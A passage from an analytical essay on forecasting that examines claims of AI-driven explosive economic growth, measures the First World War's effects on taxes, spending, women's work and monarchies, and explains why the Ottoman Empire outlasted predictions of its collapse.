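Earlier hyperbolic forecasts failed in the same way. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and, apparently in jest, predicted that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. The population growth rate peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved. Roodman also notes that innovations take time to spread, and that such delays prevent infinities. He takes his result as a sign that the world economy is unstable and could expand enormously or collapse, and he treats 2047 more as an indication of direction than as a predicted date.

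### Doubts about the ancient figures

Nobody measured world output in 5000 BC, so the early part of Roodman's series relies on estimates. It begins with 4 million people in 10,000 BC and assigns each an income of $400 a year, a conventional estimate of bare subsistence. For most of history, the series is therefore essentially a population estimate. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel (2020) argued that those population estimates are too poor to establish that growth accelerated steadily before modern times. In population data up to 1700, he found no significant tendency for growth to increase with population, but he added that the poor quality of the data undermined this result too.

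The AI researcher Paul Christiano, replying to Garfinkel, defended the claim that growth had accelerated with a calculation. Suppose population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700. If it had grown at the same rate for the previous ten thousand years, it would have increased about 13,000-fold, whereas the usual estimates imply less than a hundredfold. Growth must therefore have been slower before AD 1. But Christiano also pointed out that if population only doubled between AD 1 and 1500, the same method gives an increase of about a hundredfold over the earlier period, which is fairly close to the usual estimates. An error in the population estimate for AD 1 could therefore remove most of the evidence that growth accelerated between the start of farming and the start of industry.

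Garfinkel finds it at least as plausible that growth surged when particular limits disappeared. Foragers who kept moving could not accumulate much capital, and farming societies got nearly all their energy from plants and muscles. On this account, a larger economy does not automatically grow faster, and another surge would require a new breakthrough, which may not happen.

His critics can concede most of this, because even if growth was flat between the two transitions, both led to much faster growth. Roodman accepts that acceleration may come in episodes, but points out that Hanson's model of episodes also ends in an explosion. The blog post *A note on historical economic growth* similarly argues that separate growth modes still raise the question of whether there will be another. The past transitions show that today's growth rate isn't fixed, but not when it will change.

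The probability of a third transition depends on whether the forecaster counts years or doublings of world output. There have been two transitions in about 12,000 years, which suggests a chance of around 1% between now and 2100. But Roodman's series contains only about 15 doublings over the same period, or roughly one transition for every eight doublings. At 3% growth a year, output will double about three more times by 2100, which suggests a chance of roughly one in three. Two events are too few to support either figure with any confidence. Counting doublings makes sense if transitions come from people having ideas, since most of the people and research in history are recent, while counting years makes sense if transitions depend on rare accidents of geography or politics.

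### The case for explosive growth

Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy had estimated a 50% chance that by 2050 AI would make world output grow by 20% to 30% a year, about ten times the current rate. In a 2021 report, *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*, her colleague Tom Davidson examined whether economics ruled this out and concluded that it didn't.

Davidson explains why growth accelerated in the past and then stopped accelerating. Before the late nineteenth century, more output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. Then families in richer countries began to have fewer children, so extra output no longer produced many extra people. In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, he adds that new ideas become harder to find, so steady growth requires a growing population of researchers. Models with this feature fit the absence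 of acceleration since 1880. They also imply that growth would accelerate again if more output could again produce more researchers. AI systems able to do research would make that possible, because a company can build more computers much faster than a country can raise more scientists.

Moderate assumptions can imply fast growth. Suppose a machine does a worker's job and produces enough in a year to pay for another machine like it. If owners reinvest 30% of what these machines produce in more machines, their number grows by 30% a year, compared with about 1% for the world's population. But this assumes that the machines can do every job, and that chip factories, power stations and mines can expand as quickly.

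In a 2023 review, *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu examined nine objections to the prospect of explosive growth, including regulation, production bottlenecks and the difficulty of making AI systems do what people want. They judged most of the objections unlikely to be decisive. They concluded that explosive growth was plausible if AI could broadly substitute for human labour, but that nobody should be very confident of it. They thought the most important open questions were how strongly governments would regulate AI, how tight physical bottlenecks would be, how much superhuman abilities would be worth and how fast automation could proceed. Both have since co-founded a company that aims to automate work, so they now have an interest in one side of the question, although their conclusion was cautious.

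Bottlenecks are perhaps the most important objection, and they limit total growth as well as its speed. Suppose machines can do 90% of the work in every product and people must do the other 10%. Once everyone has moved to the remaining tasks, ten times as much human effort goes into them, so output can rise at most tenfold. Growing at 30% a year, the economy would reach that limit in about nine years. Human bottlenecks could therefore prevent endless acceleration and still allow a decade of growth unlike any on record.

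### Top speeds for different outcomes

The fastest cases become easier to compare when grouped by what they measure.

| Outcome | Fastest case | Speed | Favourable conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One technical measure | Atomic bomb, 1945 | Over 2,000-fold in one step | New physics, huge state spending |
| Output of one industry | US military aircraft, 1940–44 | 16-fold in four years | Known designs, guaranteed buyer, idle workers |
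| A new medical product | Covid-19 vaccine, 2020 | Under 11 months from sequence to authorisation | Earlier research, advance orders, overlapping trials |
| National institutions | Meiji Japan, 1868–73 | Main reforms within about five years | Foreign models, military threat, new regime |
| A rich economy, briefly | United States, 1940–44 | About 15% a year | War, unemployment at the start |
| A poorer economy, for decades | China after 1978 | About 10% a year | Technology available from abroad |
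| World output, for decades | 1950–73 | About 5% a year | Postwar recovery and catch-up |

Broader transformations have had lower top speeds. A forecast that AI will transform one industry in four years is within the historical range if the product already works and someone with money wants it urgently. World output growth of 30% a year would be about six times the fastest sustained rate on record, and fast change in single industries does not make it more likely. People who forecast such growth have to rely on the mechanism Davidson describes, in which machines replace people as the source of both labour and ideas.

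## Using the First World War as a case of sudden upheaval

The First World War changed taxes, work, voting and systems of government almost as fast as American factories built up bomber production in the 1940s. Hardly anyone had planned these changes, whereas the factories built bombers because the government wanted them. The war is good evidence of how quickly institutions can change under pressure. But much was already changing in 1914, so a forecaster who attributes every difference between 1913 and 1920 to the war will exaggerate its effect.

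### What people expected

In 1898 the Warsaw banker Ivan Bloch published six volumes on the future of war. He argued that modern rifles and artillery would drive soldiers into trenches, that attacks over open ground would fail, and that a war between great powers would drag on until hunger and debt broke up the societies fighting it. He hoped governments would see this and give up war. The journalist Norman Angell argued in *The Great Illusion* (1910) that conquest was no longer profitable, because an army that looted a foreign capital would ruin banks and customers its own country depended on. Many readers took him to mean that there would be no war, though he claimed only that nobody would profit from one.

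Bloch accurately predicted what the fighting would be like. But the damage a war would do is a poor reason to think it unlikely, since governments may not believe the warnings or may fear the alternative to war more. Forecasters have to estimate how bad a disaster would be separately from how likely it is.

Investors had money at stake, so their behaviour is better evidence of how likely people thought a war was. In *Political risk and the international bond market* (2006), the historian Niall Ferguson used bond prices and financial press editorials to see how political events had affected the London market since the 1840s. Events moved prices much less between 1881 and 1914 than between 1843 and 1880, and investors apparently didn't see the war coming. Prices fell steeply only in the last days of July 1914. The London Stock Exchange closed on the 31st and stayed shut for five months.

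Ferguson's *Political Risk and the International Bond Market* (2005), an earlier version of the study, notes a widespread belief that a major European war would hit financial markets hard. *The Economist* thought it obvious that governments would have to borrow heavily and that interest rates would rise. If investors made a mistake, it was about the war's probability or timing rather than the harm it would do.

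We can't infer from calm prices exactly what probability of war investors had in mind. Suppose a bond is worth £100 in peace and £70 in war. If investors give war a probability p, they will pay about 100 − 30p pounds. When p rises from 2% to 5%, the price falls only from £99.40 to £98.50, and ordinary financial news could easily hide that. Investors in June 1914 clearly didn't think war was likely, but they may have thought it possible. If they gave it a 5% chance, the outbreak of a single war doesn't prove that their estimate was badly calibrated.

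Investors may also have had good reasons for confidence. *Financial Globalization and Emerging Market Bond Prices* considers whether they accepted low returns on poorer countries' bonds before 1914 because creditors had become better protected. It finds that improved economic fundamentals explain part of the fall in those returns but leave an important part unexplained.

From 2005 Niall Ferguson warned that investors were again ignoring political danger because money was plentiful, as he thought they had before 1914. A financial crisis soon followed, but Ferguson (2008) acknowledged that it hadn't been caused by an escalation of violence in the Middle East, the trigger his analogy had suggested. The analogy had still drawn attention to a real weakness in the markets.

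### Before, during and after

Four measures show how differently the war's apparent effects developed.

| Outcome | Before the war | During or soon after | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK government spending, share of GDP | 13% (1913) | 26% (1920) | 30% (1937) |
| Top US income tax rate | 7% (1913) | 77% (1918) | 25% (1925) |
| Total tax on a British income of £10,000 | 8% (1913) | 43% (1918) | 39% (1937) |
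| French women in the labour force, excluding farm owners | 31% (1911) | 35% (1921) | 28% (1936) |

British spending and taxes on the rich stayed high after the war. Steuerle and Carasso's *A Brief History of the Top Tax Rate* records that most of the American tax increase was gone within seven years of the armistice. A smaller share of French women worked in 1936 than before the war.

British government spending reached about half of GDP at the height of the war, then fell to about twice its pre-war share. The economists Alan Peacock and Jack Wiseman called this the displacement effect in 1961. They argued that in peacetime, the taxes people will tolerate limit government spending. People accept much higher taxes in a war, and once they are used to them, the government can keep some of the extra revenue for things it couldn't afford before. In Britain, much of the extra spending went on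 interest on the war debt, so the state's other activities grew much less than the doubling suggests.

Some of the growth would probably have happened anyway. Britain had begun paying old-age pensions in 1909 and set up national insurance in 1911. To allow for such trends, a forecaster can compare countries that fought with countries that stayed out, a method called difference-in-differences:

effect of the war = change in belligerents − change in neutrals.

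The economists Vito Tanzi and Ludger Schuknecht published suitable figures in 2000. Between 1913 and about 1920, government spending as a share of GDP rose by an average of 11.8 percentage points in Britain, France, Germany and Italy, and by 2.4 points in the Netherlands, Norway, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland, a gap of 9.4 points. By 1937 both groups had added about four more points, so the gap was about the same, though Germany was rearming by then.

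This subtraction assumes that spending in both groups would have followed parallel paths without the war, and that the war didn't affect the neutrals. The second assumption is certainly false. The Dutch and Swiss governments kept large armies ready for years, and blockades and inflation hurt every neutral country. If the war also raised spending in the neutral countries, 9.4 points underestimates its total effect.

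### Taxes on the rich

The political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage collected top income tax rates in 20 countries over two centuries and compared countries that mobilised for mass warfare with countries that didn't. The Russell Sage Foundation's *The Conscription of Wealth* defines mobilisation as having at least 2% of the population in the military. Daniel Hemel, in *Taxation as Compensation*, a review of their 2016 book, reports that the average top rate rose from 4% to 63% between 1913 and 1920 in countries that mobilised, and from 10% to 17% in the others. The 63% figure may be too high, because the chart of these averages in Scheve and Stasavage's *Taxing the Rich* (2015) has a scale that stops at 50%. But even if the average were 40%, the effect would be 29 points after subtracting the change in the other countries.

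Scheve and Stasavage also pooled data on mass wars over two centuries, in five-year steps, and estimated that mobilisation raised the top tax rate by 15 to 17 percentage points. They found no evidence that giving all men the vote raised it. The model that gives the 15-point estimate also carries over 79% of each country's rate from five years earlier, so a single 15-point rise would shrink to about 12 points after five years, 9 after ten and 6 after twenty.

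This gradual decline helps to reconcile two descriptions of what happened later, since an effect can last for decades and still disappear within a century. The economist Juliana Londoño Vélez, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Does war drive progressive income taxation?* (2015), found that the effect of mass wars on progressive taxation persisted after the wars ended. Scheve and Stasavage, in *Why Might Governments Tax the Rich?*, call the period of high taxes on the rich temporary. They note that top rates fell in the later twentieth century even as total tax revenue kept growing, to an average of 43% of GDP.

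Dates within a single country help to separate what the war started from what it only enlarged. According to an excerpt from Scheve and Stasavage's book, before the war began the British government had proposed a slightly lower income tax for 1914. By 1920 the top rate was 60%, so Britain's pre-war plans can't account for the rise. In Canada, the finance minister was still rejecting an income tax in April 1917. The government announced conscription in May and introduced an income tax in July. France, however, passed its income tax on 15 July 1914, after 44 years of argument and about two weeks before it mobilised. Comparing 1913 with 1918 would wrongly credit the war with creating the French tax.

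Scheve and Stasavage think that conscription changed people's idea of a fair tax. Because the state was making poor men risk their lives, it seemed fair to make rich men give up more of their money, and campaigners in several countries demanded the "conscription of wealth". A rival explanation is that governments needed the money to repay enormous debts. Tchaouchev (2025), in *The Costs of War*, tried to separate the two by comparing places that shared the same national debt but had lost different numbers of men. He located the homes of nearly 840,000 British war dead and estimated the death rate among conscripts in each constituency in England and Wales. For each extra percentage point in the death rate, left-wing parties gained about 0.47 percentage points of the vote at elections from 1918 to 1935. Members of Parliament from the worst-hit places were also more likely to vote for progressive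 taxes, and the link was strongest among Conservatives. His results support the fairness explanation, though he accepts that debt probably mattered too.

The effect also varied among the countries that fought. Haffert (2019), in *War mobilization or war destruction?*, found that governments raised taxes on the rich much less where war had destroyed a lot of capital, because they wanted owners to rebuild. Torregrosa-Hetland and Sabaté, in *Income Taxes and Redistribution in the Early Twentieth Century*, found that income taxes came to redistribute more in neutral Sweden as well as in Britain and the United States, though by different amounts.

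### Women's work in France

Boehnke and Gay, in *The Missing Men*, compared places within France and found that the war had a lasting effect on women's employment. This effect is not apparent in the national figures, where women's share of the labour force rose by nearly four points between 1911 and 1921 but had fallen below its pre-war level by 1926.

France drafted eight million of its ten million men aged 15 to 50, and 1.3 million died in combat. Boehnke and Gay collected the military record of every one of them and calculated a death rate for each of 87 départements, the country's administrative districts. They then used seven censuses from 1901 to 1936 to estimate

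women's participation = β × death rate × (1 after 1918, 0 before) + a constant for each département + a constant for each census year + adjustments for rural population.

The département constants remove lasting local differences, and the year constants remove changes that affected the whole country equally. The estimate of β was 0.35, so women's participation was 3.5 percentage points higher after the war where 20% of men had died instead of 10%. It stayed higher throughout the 1920s and 1930s.

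Death rates were not random, because the army withdrew skilled workers from the front to make weapons, so men from industrial areas were more likely to survive than men from the countryside. This would bias the comparison if women's work had already been growing faster in rural areas, but before the war it had followed much the same trend in places with high and low death rates. Men's participation did not respond to the death rate after the war, so a general local boom is an unlikely explanation. As a further check, Boehnke and Gay used differences in death rates between conscripts a year apart in age, who had entered the war with different amounts of training. This gave a larger but less precise estimate of 5.4 points.

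Widows on small pensions accounted for nearly half of the effect, and single women who had fewer men to marry probably accounted for much of the rest. Women's work in munitions factories doesn't explain the effect, because wartime employment was unrelated to the death rate and didn't lead to more work afterwards.

The local increase and the national decline are compatible. The average death rate was 15%, and multiplying it by 0.35 gives an effect of about 5 percentage points. Without the deaths, participation in 1926 might have been around 25% instead of 30%. This is an extrapolation, because the method excludes any effect the war had equally across France. But it shows how a before-and-after comparison can hide an effect when the underlying trend moves in the opposite direction.

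### Trade and monarchies

World trade shrank during the war, regained its 1913 volume around the mid-1920s, and collapsed again after 1929. Someone comparing 1913 with 1933 could easily blame the war for damage done by the Depression and the tariffs that came with it. But the effects of the war and the Depression are hard to separate completely, because many economic historians think war debts and the troubled return to the gold standard made the Depression worse.

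Political regimes changed more abruptly. Four monarchies fell between 1917 and 1922, and none has returned. Tsar Nicholas II abdicated in March 1917, after three centuries of Romanov rule. The German and Austro-Hungarian monarchies fell within days of each other in November 1918. Turkish nationalists abolished the sultanate in 1922, and Ottoman History Podcast's *WWI and the End of the Ottoman Empire* (2026) credits the war with ending six centuries of Ottoman rule.

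Comparing these four countries with others suggests that losing the war mattered more than fighting in it. Britain, Italy, Belgium and Romania were on the winning side and kept their monarchies, as did neutral Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden. Bulgaria is an exception, since it lost but kept its monarchy when its king abdicated in favour of his son. Monarchies were already in trouble before 1914. Portugal's fell in 1910 and China's in 1912, and Russia's had barely survived a revolution in 1905, during a losing war with Japan. One or two of the four might have fallen by 1930 without the war, but it would be a strange coincidence for all of them to fall within six years.

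### Did the war give women the vote?

British women over 30 who met a property qualification won the vote in February 1918. German and Austrian women won it that November, and the United States amended its constitution in 1920. People often describe these reforms as a reward for women's war work.

Women's suffrage was already spreading before the war. New Zealand had introduced it in 1893, Australia in 1902 (though it excluded most Aboriginal women), Finland in 1906 and Norway in 1913. In Britain, a suffrage bill passed an important vote in the House of Commons by a large majority in 1911, and a similar one failed by only 14 votes in 1912. The war therefore didn't create the demand, but adoption clearly sped up, from four countries in twenty years to more than a dozen between 1915 and 1920.

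Neutral countries took part in this wave too. Denmark gave women the vote in 1915, the Netherlands did so in 1919, and Sweden passed its reform between 1919 and 1921, while Spanish women waited until 1931 and Swiss women until 1971. Among six European belligerents, Britain, Germany and Austria had acted by 1921, while France waited until 1944, Italy until 1945 and Belgium until 1948 to give women equal voting rights. The share that had acted by 1921 was therefore 60% for the neutrals and 50% for the belligerents. Adding Canada and the United States raises the belligerents' share to 63%, so the comparison is too small to show whether fighting in the war made reform more or less likely.

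The neutral countries were also following events elsewhere. Swedish conservatives had resisted votes for women for years and gave way in late 1918, when revolution in Germany made them fear one at home. If that fear is why they gave way, the war hastened reform in Sweden even though it never fought. In Denmark, by contrast, politicians had been working on a new constitution with votes for women since before the war, so the reform of 1915 may only have coincided with the fighting.

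The war comes closest to being the cause of women's suffrage in Germany, where the old regime had refused women the vote and the revolutionary government that replaced it granted it within days. The Social Democrats had demanded this since 1891, but without defeat they would have had to wait for power. In Britain the war probably hastened a reform that had nearly passed already. Soldiers serving abroad had lost their right to vote because they no longer met the residence rules, so Parliament had to rewrite those rules, which gave suffragists a chance to press their case. The idea that the vote was a reward for war work fits poorly, because the age limit of 30 excluded most of the young women who had made shells. French women had worked in munitions factories too, but in 1922 the Senate rejected a bill to enfranchise them that the Chamber of Deputies had passed in 1919.

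A forecaster can record these effects as the number of years by which the war brought a change forward. If British women would otherwise have won the vote in 1922, the number is four. If a hostile government would have delayed it until 1930, the number is twelve. Nobody can know which is right, but either number is more useful than counting every British woman's vote since 1918 as a result of the war.

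### How fast, and why

Some institutions changed as much in about five years as they would have in decades at their earlier pace. According to Tanzi and Schuknecht's figures, British government spending rose by 3.3% of GDP between 1870 and 1913, and by 13.5% between 1913 and 1920. By the measure that AI Impacts used for technologies, this put spending nearly 170 years ahead of its earlier trend. The jump is so large partly because spending had grown so slowly before the war.

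Other institutions barely changed, even in the same countries. France lost over a million men, yet French women did not get the vote for another quarter of a century. Britain and France ended the war with larger colonial empires. So forecasters can't use the war to estimate a single speed for social change under pressure. Institutions changed most where the state suddenly needed something from its citizens, such as soldiers or taxes, or where defeat had removed the people blocking reform.

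A new technology need not do either of these things. Scheve and Stasavage include technology in their explanation because railways let states supply mass armies, and they expect drones and precision weapons to make such armies less useful. But railways had been running for more than eighty years by 1914, and they contributed to a 60% income tax only because governments used them to fight a war.

AI could even make tax reform less likely. Hemel suggests that ordinary people won higher taxes on the rich because the state could not fight without them, which gave them bargaining power. If he is right, a technology that made workers and soldiers easier to replace would weaken the pressure that raised tax rates so quickly after 1914. A forecaster who expects AI to bring reform at wartime speed would have to explain what would replace that pressure.

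## Using the Ottoman Empire as a case of a long-lived institution

The First World War, which raised income taxes so quickly, also ended the Ottoman Empire, whose fall people had been expecting for well over a century. On 9 January 1853 Tsar Nicholas I told the British ambassador in St Petersburg, Sir Hamilton Seymour, that the empire was "a very sick man" who might slip away one of these days. In February he said that the sick man was dying. Turkish nationalists abolished the sultanate in November 1922, 69 years later and five years after the Tsar's own dynasty lost power.

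Seymour's dispatches, published in 1854 in The Spectator's *Secret Correspondence of the Emperor of Russia with the British Government*, record two well-informed people reasoning differently about how long the Ottoman Empire would last. The Tsar took the inside view and listed what could bring it down: a foreign war, a feud between reformers and the old Turkish party, or a Christian uprising. All three happened within 25 years, and the empire survived them. Seymour agreed that the empire was sick, but he argued from its record. He said that "countries do not die in such a hurry" and that Turkey had long faced difficulties that many people thought insurmountable.

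The British foreign secretary, Lord John Russell, objected that the forecast had no date. When European powers agreed how to divide the inheritance of an ailing king of Spain, they knew he could not live much longer, whereas the end of the Ottoman Empire might come "twenty, fifty, or a hundred years hence". Calling the empire a sick man made its end seem near, but nobody knew how long empires normally last.

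The Tsar also had an interest in the outcome. Seymour suspected that a ruler who insisted so strongly that his neighbour would fall had decided that the time for it had come. A Russian memorandum delivered in March was much more cautious than the Tsar had been in conversation, calling the collapse an "uncertain and remote contingency". Russell warned that planning for the collapse could help cause it, because news of a partition agreement would encourage the sultan's enemies and discourage his troops. In July 1853 the Tsar sent an army into Ottoman territory on the Danube. Britain and France joined the war on the sultan's side, and Russia lost.

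### Other predictions of the end

Nicholas was neither the first nor the last to expect the empire to fall.

| Year | Prediction or plan | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1721 | A character in Montesquieu's *Persian Letters* predicts that a conqueror will triumph there within two centuries | Allied troops entered Constantinople in 1918, after 197 years |
| 1782 | Catherine the Great proposes that Russia and Austria drive the Ottomans from Europe and crown her grandson in Constantinople | Russia annexed Crimea the next year but never took the city |
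| 1788 | The French traveller Volney argues that the empire is close to collapse | It lasted another 134 years |
| 1844 | Nicholas I tells British ministers that Turkey is a dying man | It lasted another 78 years |
| 1853 | Nicholas I repeats the diagnosis to Seymour | It lasted another 69 years |

Marx and Engels, writing in 1853, also called the Ottoman Empire a "decaying empire", with forces breaking it up from within. A few famous remarks can't supply a base rate, but the forecasters who did best were those who gave the widest time ranges. Montesquieu allowed two centuries, and the actual figure of 69 years is well within Russell's range of 20 to 100.

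### How the empire lasted

The sociologist Karen Barkey argued in *Empire of Difference* (2008) that the sultans held a large and varied empire together by bargaining with powerful local families. Karaman and Pamuk (2010), in *Ottoman State Finances in European Perspective, 1500–1914*, describe one such arrangement, tax farming, in which an investor paid the state for the right to collect a district's taxes and kept whatever he raised beyond that payment. From the late seventeenth century the state sold these rights for life. In the eighteenth century, one or two thousand people in Istanbul and another five to ten thousand in the provinces controlled a large part of the state's revenue, so many influential people had money to lose if the empire fell. The government also encouraged rival families to compete for contracts, and sometimes confiscated a family's estates or executed its leaders.

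This bargain weakened the central government. The central treasury's share of what taxpayers paid fell from 46% in 1527–28 to 25% in 1661–62. Between 1700 and 1780 Russia's army grew from 52,000 men to 408,000, while the Ottoman army shrank from 130,000 to 120,000. Karaman and Pamuk think historians who credit the bargain with keeping the empire together have given too little weight to these losses. The two sides tried to make the bargain permanent in an 1808 agreement, but neither honored the agreement, and later sultans took much of the notables' power away.

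Rival powers often preferred the empire to whatever might replace it. Nicholas told Seymour that he would go to war rather than see Britain or France hold Constantinople, Greece become a powerful state, or the empire break up into small republics. Britain would not accept permanent Russian control of the city. Each power might have liked to take Constantinople, but would rather leave it to the sultan than see a rival get it. In 1833, Nicholas had sent troops to protect the sultan from a rebellious governor of Egypt. In 1878, when a Russian army had come within a few miles of Constantinople, Britain sent its fleet, and a congress in Berlin returned some of the land the sultan had just signed away.

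The Ottomans also reformed their own state. In 1826 Sultan Mahmud II destroyed the janissaries, an infantry corps that had resisted earlier reforms. A new army grew from about 2,000 men at the start of the century to 120,000 by the late 1830s. The Tanzimat, or "reordering", began in 1839 with promises of secure property, regular taxes and orderly conscription, and later created new courts and schools.

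Some reforms went badly. The government tried to abolish tax farming in 1839, but it had too few officials in the provinces, so revenue collapsed and it had to bring the tax farmers back. Nadir Ozbek argues that tax farming, which remained important throughout the century, made more sense in its setting than its reputation for backwardness suggests. The government also paid for part of its early reforms and wars by putting less silver in its coins. Their silver content fell by more than 80% between 1808 and 1839, and prices rose more than fivefold.

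In the long run, however, the treasury gained a great deal. Karaman and Pamuk converted Ottoman budgets into tons of silver and found that central revenue was barely higher in the 1780s than in the 1560s, but then grew more than fifteenfold by the First World War. Modern troops and railways helped the government cut the share of taxes that intermediaries kept. Karaman and Pamuk suggest that this money helped the empire survive until the war. That is plausible, but they cannot show what would have happened without it. Other European states were also collecting more, and most still had much more to spend. The Ottomans began borrowing abroad in 1854 and stopped paying in 1876. In 1881 their creditors halved the nominal debt in return for control of several taxes.

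One case can't show how much each of these causes mattered, partly because they depended on each other. Foreign protection in the 1850s gave the reforms time to raise revenue, and the reforms made it easier for British ministers to justify that protection at home.

### Was the empire in decline?

Older histories describe the empire as declining from the late sixteenth century. If so, it spent more than half its existence in decline. Someone in 1853 could hardly have used a description that fitted for over three hundred years to judge whether the empire would end in five years or a hundred. These historians also knew that the empire had ended in 1922, so each lost battle looked to them like a step towards its end.

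Many historians now describe the same centuries as a period of adaptation. Şevket Pamuk attributes the empire's durability to pragmatism and selective change. The state repeatedly changed how it taxed and borrowed, but kept state ownership of land, urban guilds and limits on private wealth until the nineteenth century.

This criticism can go too far. In Karaman and Pamuk's figures, Ottoman revenue did not fall much between the sixteenth and eighteenth centuries, but most rivals' revenue rose sharply. The empire was therefore falling behind, but it was not necessarily collapsing, since a state can survive for a very long time while weaker than its neighbours if they don't agree to destroy it.

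### The same name in 1800 and 1914

The sultans of 1800 and 1914 belonged to the same family and lived in the same city, but they ruled very different states.

| | About 1800 | 1914 |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | Most of the Balkans, Anatolia, the Arab lands and, at least in name, the North African coast as far as Algiers | Eastern Thrace, Anatolia and the Arab lands from Syria to Yemen |
| Army | Janissaries, troops raised by provincial notables and a small new corps | Conscripts under a general staff, with German advisers |
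| Law | Islamic courts and sultans' decrees, with separate courts for Christians and Jews | Written codes, many on French models, new state courts and an elected parliament, alongside religious courts |
| Finance | Several treasuries, with intermediaries keeping about two-thirds of net receipts | A single budget and far higher revenue, but foreign creditors controlled some taxes |

Ursinus (2012) calls the change in taxation fundamental because it affected what the state raised, who collected it and for whom, and the principles behind it.

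The Tsar's forecast was therefore badly wrong if it was about the survival of the sultan's throne, but much less wrong if it was about the survival of the empire as it existed in 1853. In February of that year he suggested to Seymour that, once the empire fell, Serbia, Bulgaria and the principalities that later formed Romania could become separate states, and Britain could take Egypt and Crete. By 1914 Serbia, Romania and Bulgaria were independent, Britain had occupied Egypt, and Crete had joined Greece. Most of the break-up he described had happened while a sultan still ruled in Constantinople.

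Parts of the Ottoman state also continued under a new name. Most of the empire's officers and civil servants went on to work for the Turkish Republic, which finished paying its share of the Ottoman debt in 1954. A forecaster who predicts, for example, that universities will survive the arrival of advanced AI should likewise specify whether this means institutions called universities or institutions that still teach most young professionals.

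### Why printing came late

Long-lived institutions can also delay a technology, and the standard Ottoman example is printing. Johannes Gutenberg introduced his press in Mainz in about 1450, and by 1480 Western Europe had more than 110 presses. The first officially approved Ottoman press to use Arabic script, which was then the script for Turkish, published its first book in 1729.

Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin (2010), in *The Political Economy of Mass Printing*, point out that ignorance can't explain why the Ottomans were slow to adopt the printing press. Jewish refugees from Spain were allowed to set up a press in Istanbul in 1493, and Armenians had one in the 1560s, provided they didn't print in Arabic script. A general dislike of new technology doesn't explain the delay either, since Ottoman troops started using firearms within a few decades of first encountering them in the 1380s.

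Their explanation is that rulers judged each technology by its effect on tax revenue, which depended on whether subjects thought the sultan had a right to rule. In their model,

revenue = β₀S₀ · θ · exp(γθ).

S₀ is the surplus that subjects produce, and β₀ determines how much of it the ruler can collect. θ is 1 if people may not use the technology at all, and is higher the more productively they may use it. γ measures the technology's effect on the ruler's legitimacy, and is negative if the technology weakens it. Suppose unrestricted printing would give a θ of 1.5. The ruler then does best to allow printing freely if γ is above about −0.67, to ban it if γ is below −1, and to allow only some uses if γ is in between.

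Firearms strengthened the army that enforced taxation, so γ was positive. Printing threatened the religious scholars who taught that the sultan deserved obedience, because much of their authority came from passing on knowledge in person. European rulers had less to lose from printing, since universities had already broken the Church's control over books and rulers had found other ways to justify their power. By the eighteenth century the Ottoman religious hierarchy had lost much of its standing, partly because a few families dominated its highest posts. Provincial notables had become more important to the sultan, and in 1726 he permitted printing in Arabic script on non-religious subjects.

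The evidence for an earlier ban is weaker than many accounts suggest. Historians have often cited a decree of 1485 that supposedly made printing punishable by death, but nobody has produced it. One critic noted in 1916 that the Ottoman archives held no decrees from before 1553. Coşgel and colleagues accept these doubts but infer that some severe restriction existed, because printers needed special permission in 1726. An abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Did Ottoman Sultans ban print?* (2023) objects more broadly that asking why the Ottomans took so long to print assumes Europe's experience was the normal one.

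Religious scholars also did much to establish the new presses. *Reconsidering the Role of Ulema and Scribal Actors in the Ottoman Transition* (Başaran, 2023) shows that the chief religious authority assigned three judges to check the accuracy of the first printed books, and that senior judges revived the press after its founder died. A religious scholar was the first director of the imperial press set up in 1797. This is good evidence against the idea that scholars were always hostile to printing, but it all dates from after the sultan had given permission, so it doesn't show what scholars wanted in 1500.

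I think the most serious problem for the legitimacy explanation is what happened after 1726. Ottoman presses published only 33 books in the rest of the century. If a ban had been holding back strong demand, we would expect far more. Literacy was perhaps 2% or 3% even around 1800, so few people could have bought books. Coşgel and colleagues reply that literacy was low partly because there were so few printed books to read. That could be true, but then we can't tell how much of the 279-year delay the sultans caused. Printing grew quickly only after the government founded an official newspaper press in 1831. New presses published 278 books over the next ten years. A government may therefore allow a technology a century before people start to use it widely.

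### How the end came

Italy invaded Ottoman Libya in 1911, and in 1912–13 the Balkan states took nearly all of the empire's remaining European territory. Ottoman leaders feared Russia and wanted a powerful ally, so they signed a secret treaty with Germany in August 1914. Their fleet attacked Russian ports that October. The army repelled an Allied invasion at Gallipoli and captured a British force at Kut in Mesopotamia. From 1915 the government deported and massacred its Armenian subjects, killing around a million people or more.

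The rivalry that had protected the empire had meanwhile disappeared. In 1915 Britain and France promised Constantinople to Russia, their wartime ally, although they had opposed Russian control of the city for generations. The Ottomans surrendered in October 1918, and Allied troops occupied the capital. In 1920 the sultan's government signed a treaty that gave up much of its remaining territory. An Ottoman general, Mustafa Kemal, led a nationalist movement that rejected the treaty and defeated a Greek invasion. His assembly in Ankara then abolished the sultanate.

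Historians disagree about whether the First World War ended an Ottoman state that was already failing. Those who think it was failing point to its lost provinces, its foreign debt and the violence between its peoples. Others stress its leaders' choices. Mustafa Aksakal's *The War That Made the Middle East* reexamines the decisions of the empire's last years. Hasan Kayalı argued in *Imperial Resilience* (2021) that even defeat in 1918 had not settled the empire's fate.

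A state about to fall apart would have struggled to fight on several fronts for four years, as the Ottoman Empire did in the First World War, so I think the empire of 1914 could probably have lasted for some time in peace. But its weakness and the war were not separate causes of its collapse. The empire entered the war partly because its leaders doubted it could survive without an ally.

Even an accurate diagnosis of a state's weakness is little help in predicting when it will collapse. Suppose a crisis big enough to threaten a state has a 20% chance of occurring in any decade, and that a strong state has a 10% chance of collapsing in such a crisis while a weak one has a 50% chance. The probability of collapse is then 2% per decade for the strong state and 10% for the weak one. The weak state is five times as likely to collapse in a given decade, but it will probably still exist in fifty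 years. The date of collapse depends mostly on when a crisis comes, and a diplomat studying Ottoman finances in 1853 could not have used them to predict the assassination in Sarajevo in 1914.

### Russia, whose fall was also predicted early

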